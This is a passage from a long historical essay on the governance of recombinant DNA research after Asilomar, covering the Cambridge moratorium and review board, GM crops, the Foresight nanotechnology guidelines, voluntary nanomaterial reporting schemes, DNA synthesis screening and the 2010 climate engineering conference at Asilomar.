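In February 1976 Harvard placed a notice in the classified section of the *Cambridge Chronicle*. It invited the public to a meeting about plans to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". Few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of local regulation around Boston, notes that Harvard had not mentioned recombinant DNA.

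Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might catch something, and Carroll Williams said he would move his office. The university's research policy committee still approved the experiments on 4 June. In The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*, the committee's chairman, Francis Pipkin, says, "There is no evidence from which to decide," and adds that nobody had reason to think the work "ultra-dangerous".

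Scientists who opposed the laboratory had invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the committee's review. On 8 June a local weekly ran a cover story, which one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed. Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to relieve the parking shortage.

Vellucci called public hearings, the first on the day the NIH released its guidelines. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most densely populated cities. The Asilomar scheme did not address this question, since it matched precautions to organisms without considering who lived nearby. When a Harvard biochemist gave assurances of safety, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River.

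At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council could do this because Massachusetts cities had broad powers, which Scheffler rightly emphasizes, to prevent anything that might injure public health. These powers let Cambridge block Harvard's experiments, but only on health grounds, so a resident who objected to engineering human beings had to argue about health risks instead.

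### Seventy-five hours of testimony

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of biologists, because he doubted he could find any without preconceived views and because people had complained about scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest. He instead appointed residents, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, an infectious disease physician and a nun who worked for a hospital. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, taught at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the controversy. The city's health commissioner was the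 first chairman but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

The members met for over four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, prominent advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Cambridge Day (2026) compares them to a jury, and Scheffler reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

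In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The universities would have to strengthen their safety committees, check whether organisms were escaping and monitor the health of laboratory staff, and a new city committee would supervise them. The board also asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could detect diseases that take years to appear. The city council adopted the recommendations in February and banned P4 work. Time described the new standards as only slightly stricter than the NIH's. But David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, wrote to the provost of MIT, "We need to be cloning now," and complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed.

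The lay members did widen the list of hazards, adding slow diseases and the possibility that precautions would work less well in a busy laboratory than in a test. They also said that scientists should not settle such matters among themselves. But they still relied on containment to deal with the hazards. In their report, they called the philosophical issues "beyond the scope of our charge", although they asked for the broadest possible public discussion of them, including whether all knowledge is worth pursuing. Their question had been narrow from the start, because Sullivan had asked them only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge.

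Park and Thacher, who would have liked a more radical report, concede that it would have been "bizarre" for the board to widen its own inquiry when no popular movement was pressing for it. The result counts against the expectation that lay membership cures narrowing, since people with no stake in the research, who were free to recommend a ban, came fairly close to the scientists' own rules. This doesn't show that the scientists had asked the right question, because Sullivan never invited the board to ask a different one. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that in December 1977 three former board members urged the new city committee to conduct a broad review.

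### Sixteen bills and no law

Scientists and drug companies that had opposed any legal control began to support a national law in March 1977. According to Park and Thacher, they hoped it would stop other cities from restricting the research as Cambridge had. Kennedy's bill, however, let towns set stricter rules of their own. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes how it would also have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. A rival bill from Representative Rogers relied on local safety committees, with a third of their members from outside the laboratory's institution.

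In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written in 1997 for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills over a few years, none of which became law. Biologists had lobbied hard. At a conference in June 1977, many of them said that they and others had exaggerated the hazards. Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the magazine Distillations. Luck also played some part. Victor McElheny, who had covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, recalls in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) that Kennedy's legislation died in a House committee partly because two chairmen disliked each other. In New York, the legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it as a limit on academic freedom.

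The contents of the failed bills are better evidence about narrowing than their failure is. Park and Thacher describe the two main bills as essentially the NIH guidelines with stiff penalties. Either would have closed the loophole for companies, which mattered, but neither dealt mainly with what companies should make or who should own it. Politicians who owed the scientists nothing had largely adopted the scientists' list of dangers. That supports the charge that Asilomar limited what others later decided, although legislators may simply have found it easier to write laws about infection than about eugenics.

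### How the hazard debate closed

In June 1977, while Congress was still considering the bills, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to ask whether K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. They concluded that it almost certainly could not. Scientists had been growing K-12 since the 1920s, and it no longer survived well in the human gut. A bacterium also needs many traits to spread disease, so adding one or two foreign genes was very unlikely to be enough. Similar evidence had been available at Asilomar, but the participants were too rushed to take it in.

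NIH scientists then tested the danger directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH first loosened the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining rules to local institutions.

In *Molecular Politics*, which compares the United States with Britain, the historian Susan Wright (1994) argues that politics helped shape this sequence, and she treats the meetings on hazards as part of "defusing the controversy". In her account, scientists remained uncertain about the dangers throughout, so no government could derive its policy from the evidence alone, and the growing biotechnology industry wanted the controls removed. Falmouth fits this reading in one respect. The participants agreed about K-12, but some objected afterwards that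 K-12 might still pass foreign genes to hardier wild strains, and advocates of looser rules often cited the meeting as if it had settled that question too.

Krimsky, too, was sceptical of the reassurances. He wrote that scientists at the Cambridge hearings had argued from analogy and made "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base". The historian Charles Weiner, whom Scheffler cites, links the loosening of federal rules to the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation. This may explain the changes made in the 1980s, but the NIH began loosening its rules two years before Reagan took office.

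British and American policy converged after 1978, probably because of both politics and new evidence. The British advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and its policy had differed from the American one since 1976. Wright attributes the convergence to international competition and pressure to deregulate. But a change in the evidence would also have led cautious and incautious governments to converge, and Walters remembers several industrialised countries relaxing their rules at about the same time. Politics helps explain why officials asked mainly about K-12 and acted so quickly on the answer, while the evidence explains why even Maxine Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining by early 1979 that the NIH was too slow.

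The safety record since then favours the scientists. In 1978 Dworkin wrote that none of the threatened harms had begun to emerge. After fifty years, *Cambridge Day* found no known public health crisis linked to the research in Cambridge or anywhere else. The early record cannot show whether containment was necessary, since researchers were using it. The later record is more informative, because far more laboratories and factories were then using the technique under much lighter rules.

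Researchers did not always comply with the NIH rules, and Cook-Deegan describes two known breaches. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH director had not yet certified. The mistake seems to have been innocent. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, which was less safe than the first. But when the laboratory's directors announced their success at a press conference in May, they did not mention the breach, and the public learned of it from a journalist in September.

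### Human genes and weapons

The second breach brought back a subject that Asilomar had left out, genetic engineering in humans. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the required approval. The NIH cut off several of his grants. In June 1980, a month before Cline's experiment, the leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations in the United States had told President Carter in a letter that no government body was adequately addressing the ethics of genetic engineering.

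The letter reached a presidential commission on bioethics whose executive director was Alexander Capron, the lawyer who had scolded the scientists at Asilomar for avoiding policy. The commission's 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, distinguished treatments that affect only the patient from changes that children would inherit, and suggested adapting the NIH committee to review the first kind. The NIH had already broadened that committee in late 1978, at the urging of the health secretary, to include more non-scientists. The committee now drew up a list of more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing gene therapy and reviewed the proposals in public. The first authorised experiment followed in 1990. The committee said it would not "at present" consider inheritable changes.

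An influential body took up the wider questions before anyone had a treatment that worked, which is the best evidence for the organisers' claim that other people would do so when the time came. However, the clergy and a scandal started this process, not any arrangement made at Asilomar, and a committee that reviews one experiment at a time is not well placed to ask where the whole field should go.

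The consensus at the reunion in 2000 was that Asilomar had worked only because it kept to safety, which is a serious point in the meeting's favour. This view comes largely from people who had attended Asilomar, but Capron, who organised the reunion and reported the consensus, had no reason to flatter them. In the piece that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpts, he also argues that a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to handle the ethical and social issues of gene editing, a limit that admirers of Asilomar tend to overlook.

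Diplomats had taken up the question of biological weapons, as the organisers could reasonably have expected. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the meeting. But it provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly built up a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped this, but the case shows that people with formal authority over a question may still be unable to deal with it.

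### Patents and company money

Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, a guest at Asilomar, had bred a bacterium to break down oil. His employer wanted a patent on the organism itself, and in June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed it by five votes to four. A campaign group had warned the court about the dangers of genetic engineering. The majority replied that such arguments belonged in Congress and that its own task was only to interpret the patent statute. Later that year Congress passed the Bayh–Dole Act, which let universities keep patents on discoveries made with federal money.

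So people with authority decided in public who could own the new biology. But they treated ownership as a matter of patent law and economic growth rather than as part of the argument about recombinant DNA, in which people at a 1977 National Academy forum had objected to private profit from publicly funded research. Fredrickson had defended scientists' freedom throughout the controversy, but according to Walters he came to worry that the balance had shifted too far towards business. The death in 1999 of Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer in a gene therapy trial, led to calls for stricter rules on researchers' financial interests.

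Residents dealt more directly with the companies in city hall. By 1980 Cambridge's biohazards committee was nearly dormant, and the city had accidentally repealed its own rules. Then Biogen, a new company founded by an international group of scientists, asked to open a laboratory. It wanted clear regulations so badly that it helped the city revive them. Officials discovered that century-old wooden sewer pipes served many nearby homes and leaked into basements, and Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste on site. The company resisted a yearly permit review, which might have stopped work after it had spent millions, and the council settled for an annual inspection.

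In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president was soon sampling water from the sewers, but Biogen kept its plans for a larger plant in Cambridge. Vellucci, who had voted against the revised rules in 1981, privately told the head of another company that he would "roast" the company at the public hearing but wanted its jobs and taxes.

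Scheffler counts about ninety communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024 and argues that they asked a broader set of questions than participants at Asilomar had. People did raise broader questions at meetings, and in one Boston neighbourhood residents attacked "venture capital bandits". The resulting rules, however, mostly covered waste, inspections and workers' health. They were an improvement on having no rules for companies, but they were still about safety.

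### Altered organisms leave the laboratory

The 1976 guidelines banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, but the NIH later allowed exceptions. In 1983 it approved a test by two University of California scientists who had removed a gene from a common leaf bacterium. The normal bacterium helps frost form, and the scientists hoped that spraying potato plants with the altered kind would protect them from frost.

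Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner who objected to genetic engineering on much wider grounds, sued. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and in 1985 an appeals court delayed the test because the NIH had not done this properly. Rifkin could win only by arguing about environmental risk, just as opponents in Cambridge had to argue about public health. The court did not consider whether farmers needed the bacterium or whether people should redesign living things. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, a few days after a company tried a similar bacterium on strawberries.

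By then the White House had issued the Coordinated Framework of 1986, which divided biotechnology among existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture possible plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes. Officials were to judge the product, not the method used to make it. The scientific argument for this is good, since a dangerous plant is dangerous however it was bred. But the framework assigned no agency to examine how a new crop would affect small farms or the ownership of seed. Coordination was poor even on safety. Fredrickson reports that by early 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee meant to coordinate the agencies.

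Still, agencies with real power had taken up the safety of deliberate release early enough to affect the first field tests. The framework met most of the scoping test for environmental hazards but very little of it for farming and ownership.

### Did narrowing cause the crop backlash?

The dates complicate the claim, often made by critics, that the European revolt against GM crops resulted from leaving those subjects out. In 1996 British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled, cheaper tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. In March that year, British ministers who had insisted that beef was safe announced that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. That autumn, American exporters began shipping GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell what they were eating. In 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that GM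 potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists strongly criticised the work, but by 1999 supermarkets were dropping GM ingredients and European governments had stopped approving new crops.

Trade also mattered. Europe was already in a dispute with the United States over beef from hormone-treated cattle, and European farmers had little to gain from seed that mainly suited their American competitors.

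The United States is the strongest evidence against blaming the backlash over GM crops on the narrow approach to risk. American officials had adopted that approach most fully, yet farmers there planted GM crops on a huge scale and most shoppers paid little attention. The European Community, which had passed laws specific to genetically modified organisms in 1990, met much more opposition. If leaving out the wider questions were enough to cause a backlash, it should have been at least as strong in America.

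Narrowing probably did contribute through the labels. In 1992 the FDA decided that GM foods needed no special label unless they differed materially from other foods. This makes sense if safety is the only question. But it removed the only easy way to refuse GM foods for European shoppers who had just learned not to trust official assurances about beef, or who did not want to buy from the company that sold the seed. The success of the labelled tomato paste suggests that many people minded the lack of choice more than the genetic modification.

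European governments that wanted to keep out a crop generally had to argue that it was unsafe. This encouraged people whose real objections were about farming or corporate power to make weak safety claims. But Norway, which was outside the European Community, passed a Gene Technology Act in 1993 that requires the authorities to consider whether a release would benefit society and contribute to sustainable development, as well as whether it is safe.

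## 1999–2009: Nanotechnology guidelines and voluntary reporting

In February 1999, twelve people spent a weekend in Monterey, California, drafting safety rules for molecular nanotechnology, which did not exist. They expected engineers to learn to build working devices out of individual molecules and then use them to manufacture almost anything. Meanwhile, companies were beginning to sell engineered particles less than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, which went into products such as sunscreens and coatings. These more ordinary materials were sold under a similar name.

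Nanoparticles and the imagined machines have little in common except size. The main worry about the machines was that they would copy themselves, which particles can't do. Toxicologists can test particles now, but nobody could test the machines because they were imaginary. Different people wrote the rules for each.

### Rules for machines that copy themselves

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who took part at Monterey, had described in a 1986 book the danger of machines that could copy themselves from whatever they found outdoors. If one such machine and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be about 17 million machines after a day and 280 trillion after two. People came to call this danger "grey goo", and Freitas and Merkle (2004) name it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* as the concern that led to the Monterey rules.

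The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit founded to prepare for nanotechnology, published the rules in June 2000 as the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who was at Monterey, describes the participants as coming from science, defence, environmental work and law. But several held posts at the institute or its partner organisation, and by 2000 Ralph Merkle worked for Zyvex, one of the first nanotechnology companies. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that people might have to give up some lines of research. The institute invited him to discuss the draft a month later and adopted one of his suggestions, about insurance. Joy, the best-known critic, influenced how the rules might be enforced, but their purpose was still to give researchers and industry "the maximum safe opportunities"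 to develop and sell the technology.

The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The drafters suggested several ways to ensure this:

- make each device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature;
- make it rely on broadcast signals, so that it cannot make copies without them;
- program in a date on which it stops working;
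- encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles the whole.

Encrypting the blueprint is meant to prevent the machines from evolving. Bacteria evolve because many copying errors leave them alive and a few help them. If every error turned the blueprint into nonsense, no altered machine would work and natural selection could not act. The fuel rule applies Sydney Brenner's idea from Asilomar, an organism that dies if it escapes, to a machine.

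The drafters cited the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective", and Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, calls the Foresight rules "consciously modeled" on biotechnology regulation. Lewis (2009) points out that the model fits badly. In 1975 biologists had a working technique and wanted to get back to using it, whereas no nanotechnologist was waiting for rules about replicators, which were still decades away.

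Reynolds also argues for writing rules early because Congress tends to discover a technology after a media scare and then legislate in a hurry, so it helps if somebody has already thought the subject through. Critics of expert-led governance worry that whoever thinks a subject through first also decides how it is framed. There is some evidence that this happened. In the nanotechnology act of 2003, Congress ordered a study of responsible development whose topics included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies, a list close to the Foresight agenda. But Congress also asked about the enhancement of human intelligence and, elsewhere in the act, called for citizens' panels, so it had not simply copied the experts' list.

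### Weapons, wealth and a count of the rules

Unlike the organisers of Asilomar, the Monterey group discussed war and money. They acknowledged that the technology raised unprecedented military problems but declined to endorse any treaty, reasoning that a ban that stopped 99.99 per cent of the work would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. By the fourth version of the guidelines, in October 2004, Reynolds's students had analysed the existing arms treaties, and the Foresight Institute warned that weapons made with the technology would probably fall outside them. The institute still advised against adding the technology itself to those treaties, because it was a means of production, though particular weapons might belong there.

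The guidelines are mostly hopeful about economics. The drafters expected material abundance for the poorest four-fifths of humanity, but conceded that it would not make people secure without education and a functioning civil society. They did not discuss the effects on workers or exporting countries whose products the machines replaced. They treated ownership mainly as something to protect from piracy or to withhold from developers who broke the rules.

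In a lecture in July 2005, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt complained that nearly half the guidelines dealt with self-replication, although their drafters seemed to consider it unnecessary and unlikely. She was discussing the fourth version, which consists of scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments rate themselves from zero to five. The complaint is accurate, since 12 of the 27 items mention self-replication, though two do so only to keep other machines free of restrictions. In the 2000 version, eight of 21 items mentioned it, so the share rose just as the drafters were accepting an argument by Drexler and Chris Phoenix that factories of small, specialised tools would be simpler and safer than replicators. Part of the rise comes from a new rule, repeated for different readers, that manufacturing systems should not use replicators at all.

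Narrowing would explain this emphasis, since uncontrolled copying was the danger that engineers could design safeguards against. Reynolds thought that the main problem with nanotechnology was "not accident, but abuse", and most of the safeguards would do less to stop someone who built a machine to do harm. Lewis similarly complains that controls on the copying machinery distract from the harder question of how whoever controls the machines will behave. But people outside the field also feared grey goo, especially after Joy's article, so the drafters were partly responding to the public. Rothblatt suggests a more tactical reading, in which banning replicators would calm people and create a "safe harbor" for everything else.

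The drafters gave reasons for going ahead, chiefly that research would continue somewhere and that poverty and disease were dangers too, and Reynolds considered prohibition at length before rejecting it. Nobody at Asilomar did as much. Yet under the guidelines a developer had only to keep a machine under control, not to show that anyone needed it.

The fourth version also distinguished molecular machines from the ordinary particles in sunscreens and coatings, and called for early toxicology studies of nanomaterials. In the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) discussed these particles at greater length and thought it "reasonable to assume" that new or extended versions of existing regulations would take care of their risks.

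### Particles already on sale

In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field. Their working group drew on a wider range of people than the Monterey or Asilomar meetings had, including the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmental campaigner Jonathon Porritt and the head of the National Consumer Council.

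The result, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which the society described as "one small area" of the field. Small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because chemical reactions happen at surfaces. A sphere of radius *r* has a surface area of 4π*r*² and a volume of 4π*r*³/3, so

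surface area ÷ volume = 3/*r*

Making particles a thousand times narrower gives each gram a thousand times as much surface. Very small particles may also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. The academies therefore wanted industry to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous and avoid releasing them until more was known. They left the wider questions to a public debate, which they said might cover "who should be the ultimate beneficiaries of public sector investment in R&D".

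So far this looks like scoping, since the academies did the technical work in detail, admitted that other questions remained, and gave them to somebody else. Whether it was depended on what the government did next. In the foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005), the science minister said the aim was regulation that would address public concerns and allow nanotechnologies to develop. The government accepted the call for dialogue but declined to fund the dedicated research centre the academies had proposed. In 2007 its own science advisers found that it had spent only about £3 million in five years on the toxicity and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

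American companies had begun to write their own procedures. In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense, later renamed the Environmental Defense Fund, published the Nano Risk Framework. A company using the framework describes a material and its intended use, follows the material from factory to disposal, and assesses hazard and exposure at each stage. Where data are missing, the company must assume a reasonable worst case. It then chooses precautions, decides whether to proceed, records its reasons and reviews the decision when new information arrives.

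A company following this procedure could decide against using a material. DuPont tried it on iron nanoparticles meant for cleaning polluted groundwater and decided not to use them at its own sites until it knew more about what they turned into. But the decision was the company's, and the worksheet includes no question about whether a product is worth the risk to people who gain nothing from it.

A coalition of about twenty organisations, including the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, Greenpeace and the ETC Group, had rejected the draft that April as "fundamentally flawed". They argued that companies often use voluntary rules to delay binding ones, and that one firm and one friendly campaign group had taken over a job that belonged to the public and its government. The partners replied that their framework was meant to support regulation, not replace it.

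### Asking companies to volunteer

Britain's environment department, Defra, admitted that it had very little evidence on the risks of engineered nanomaterials and so could not tell whether existing controls covered them. It proposed that companies and researchers send in what they knew, to allow "a more informed debate about the nature of appropriate controls". It sent the plan to more than 120 interested organisations and received 37 replies. The academies supported it on condition that it did not delay research. In the Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA's nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*, scientists liked its light touch, and Gabriel Aeppli of University College London thought the paperwork should not deter innovation.

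Defra's voluntary reporting scheme opened in September 2006. By May 2008 it had received nine submissions, none of them in the latest quarter, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008). Officials paid for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies concerned. After two years, the scheme had received eleven submissions, nine from industry and two from universities, according to the ethics centre blog CSEP Library (2009).

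The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its own scheme in January 2008 and promoted it energetically, contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. Its basic part asked for information that companies already had. A more demanding part asked them to help produce new test data. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the results:

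| | By the July 2008 deadline | By 8 December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations reporting | 16 | 29 |
| Materials covered | 91 | 123 |
| Companies agreeing to help produce new data | 1 | 4 |

The EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful", but conceded that many of the gaps it had hoped to fill remained. This verdict is generous, since an advisory group in 2005 had put the participation rate first among its tests of success. The Environmental Defense Fund (2009), which had helped to write the best-known voluntary framework, noted in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* that the submissions covered less than a tenth of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials the agency thought were probably in commercial production. DuPont had sent in completed risk worksheets, including 52 pages on a particle used as a light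 stabiliser, but few others had done so.

Companies had little incentive to report possible hazards, because doing so gave officials grounds to restrict their products and they lost nothing by keeping quiet. France introduced compulsory registration in 2013, and the EPA required a one-off report from manufacturers in 2017.

These schemes only partly fit the idea of narrowing. Critics of Asilomar could at least say that the experts had dealt thoroughly with the hazard they chose. British and American officials limited the question to toxicity and exposure, but let companies decide whether to supply the evidence.

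### What people asked when someone asked them

The academies' call for public debate set off a series of experiments, and *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) compares six of them. The NanoJury of 2005 brought together sixteen residents of Calderdale, in West Yorkshire. They first spent eight evenings on a subject they chose themselves, which was young people, exclusion and crime. They then spent ten sessions on nanotechnology and heard six witnesses.

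The jurors asked for safety tests and plain-English labels on all manufactured nanoparticles. They also wanted to know how public money was being spent, and thought it should fund technologies that help with long-term health and environmental problems. For privately funded research, they wanted public juries to consider the products' likely social effects at the outset. Participants elsewhere asked whether only manufacturers and professionals would benefit, and whether the risks would fall on poorer people. At a workshop in Zimbabwe on new ways to purify water, people talked about affordability, local ownership and who would maintain the equipment. *Governing at the Nanoscale* (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006) reports that some participants in its focus groups were uneasy about giving governments and businesses more control over everyday life.

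Few participants wanted to stop the research. About 90 per cent of players of Democs, a discussion card game, chose to let it proceed with regulation, and almost as many wanted a public dialogue about its direction. One participant in another project said it "would be a step too far" for lay people to take the decision themselves. Wynne had found much the same in fieldwork on GM crops.

These groups were small, and Gavelin and colleagues warn against treating their views as public opinion. People who chose to attend the science events of Small Talk, a programme directed by Melanie Smallman, were keener on nanotechnology than people who were paid to come and didn't know the topic in advance. Organisers who wanted the public to influence the aims of research may also have encouraged talk about aims. Still, concern with purpose and control came up in projects with quite different methods and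 sponsors.

Officials had good reasons to put toxicity first. The particles were already in skin creams, any harm would fall on workers and customers now, and experiments could detect that harm, though they could not settle questions of ownership. The lay participants agreed with this priority, since testing appears in nearly all their recommendations. *Public must be involved in nanotech policy debate* (2009) describes a European research project, DEEPEN, which concluded that existing governance was limiting public debate and might repeat the mistakes made over GM crops. But DEEPEN also advised organisers to spend less time on imagined futures and more on research that was under way.

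The reply justifies an order of work, but it would have been more convincing if officials had started the first item sooner. In March 2006, six months before Defra's scheme opened, lay members of *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*, run for the Environment Agency, supported the plan for a register but disagreed about whether it should be voluntary. Some thought a compulsory register would be more robust and inspire more confidence, and events over the next two years supported their view. The members also recommended against using nanoparticles to clean contaminated land until their long-term effects were known. DuPont made a similar decision about its iron particles a year later.

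It was also unclear who should handle the questions about purpose. In September 2005 an official had promised the NanoJury a formal reply, but nearly two years later none had come. Gavelin and colleagues partly excuse this on the grounds that the recommendations mixed science, industrial and regulatory policy and so fitted no single department. They add that no government steers a technology alone, because private investment and chance matter as well. Judged by the four checks, ordinary citizens took part and openly discussed what the experts had left out, but nobody with power had to act on what they said. The request for labels did better, as in 2009 the European Union passed a law requiring cosmetics makers to mark nanomaterials in their lists of ingredients. This would let shoppers avoid them for any reason, a choice Europeans had not had when unlabelled GM soya arrived.

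### Synthetic biologists meet in Berkeley

In 2003 Reynolds said that scientists could now build viruses in ordinary laboratories with off-the-shelf equipment, and that this was perhaps a more immediate danger than nanotechnology. Synthetic biologists, who design genetic parts and assemble them in living cells, discussed the problem in May 2006 at their second international conference, in Berkeley, California. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the university there, had worked with colleagues on measures that the scientists could adopt without waiting for a law.

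Biologists can order DNA from companies by sending them the sequence they need. In 2006, only some companies screened orders before making the DNA, by comparing them with the sequences of known pathogens and having staff examine any close match. Maurer's group proposed that scientists help improve the lists of dangerous sequences and buy only from companies that screened orders. They also proposed a confidential hotline for people worried about an experiment, and a duty to report dangerous behaviour.

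These measures addressed deliberate misuse, which Asilomar had left off its programme, so experts do sometimes take up hazards that their predecessors excluded. The added hazard was again one that a technical check could detect. The proposals would require researchers to use the right supplier, but not to explain why an organism was worth making.

Just before the meeting, more than thirty organisations, including the ETC Group, sent the scientists an open letter asking them to withdraw the proposals. Its backers included campaigners, trade unionists and specialists in biological weapons. They objected to scientists regulating themselves and wanted a broad public debate on the work's economic, environmental and human rights effects as well as its safety. Their objection is easier to accept for those broader effects than for screening orders, where delay would have left a known gap open.

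The participants did not vote on Maurer's measures. A milder statement supported screening and called for further discussion, including with people outside the field. It is hard to judge how much the letter contributed to this outcome, since some of the scientists had reservations of their own.

Screening spread as several leading DNA companies agreed on a common procedure in 2009 and the US government issued guidance, also voluntary, the following year. The wider questions received attention only after May 2010, when the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium controlled by a genome that its scientists had synthesised. President Obama then asked his bioethics commission to study the field. The commission held public hearings, considered fairness and public benefit as well as safety, and recommended neither a moratorium nor new regulations.

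## 2009–2026: Climate engineering and the limits of a technical case

In September 2009, five years after its study of nanoparticles, the Royal Society published a report on climate engineering, or deliberate, large-scale intervention to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. The society concluded that public acceptance of these methods would depend as much on social, legal and political issues as on scientific ones. Critics of Asilomar had wanted the biologists to admit something similar about recombinant DNA.

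The fiercest arguments are about reflecting sunlight. The sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere averages about 340 watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 more. Reflecting a little over 1 per cent more sunlight (4 ÷ 340) would roughly cancel the average warming from that doubling. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo threw sulphur into the stratosphere, where it formed reflective droplets that cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for around two years. People could imitate this by spraying particles from aircraft or balloons, or brighten low clouds over the sea with fine salt spray. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so if people relied on spraying for decades and then stopped, temperatures would rise very fast. Cancelling the average warming also wouldn't restore every region's rainfall, and some countries could end up worse off.

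A field test can be far too small to do any of this. Spraying a bathful of water from a balloon harms nobody. But a team does it to test a hose that could one day carry particles, so anyone who objects to that use has a reason to object to the test. In Stirling's grid, the test is a case of risk, like the airline flight, while the question of whose climate to aim for is clearly a case of ambiguity.

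### The second Asilomar

In March 2010 more than 175 people from fifteen countries spent five days at the Asilomar conference centre discussing rules for climate engineering research. Margaret Leinen, an oceanographer who ran a new non-profit, the Climate Response Fund, developed the meeting. Michael MacCracken of the Climate Institute in Washington chaired the committee that set the agenda. They openly used Paul Berg's earlier Asilomar meeting as a precedent. Berg was honorary chair, and the programme, which Schäfer (2017) quotes in *Climate engineering*, praised his meeting as a landmark of "self-regulation" by scientists.

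In *Asilomar Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*, MacCracken (2009) told colleagues that the Climate Response Fund would handle the money, with support from governments and philanthropies that had no particular view on the outcome. Partners included the Australian state of Victoria, the Royal Society and the Environmental Defense Fund, which had helped DuPont write its nanotechnology framework. But the Climate Response Fund had ties to Climos, a San Francisco climate engineering company, according to KQED's *Concerns Abound as Geoengineering Conference Opens* (2010). Ken Caldeira, a prominent climate scientist, gave the possible conflict of interest as one reason for staying away. In *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting*, a scientist who declined to come calls the organising committee's integrity "beyond reproach" but suspects the fund of using its guests'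 credibility to raise money. On the opening day, the fund's board promised never to pay for field experiments, which reassured some doubters.

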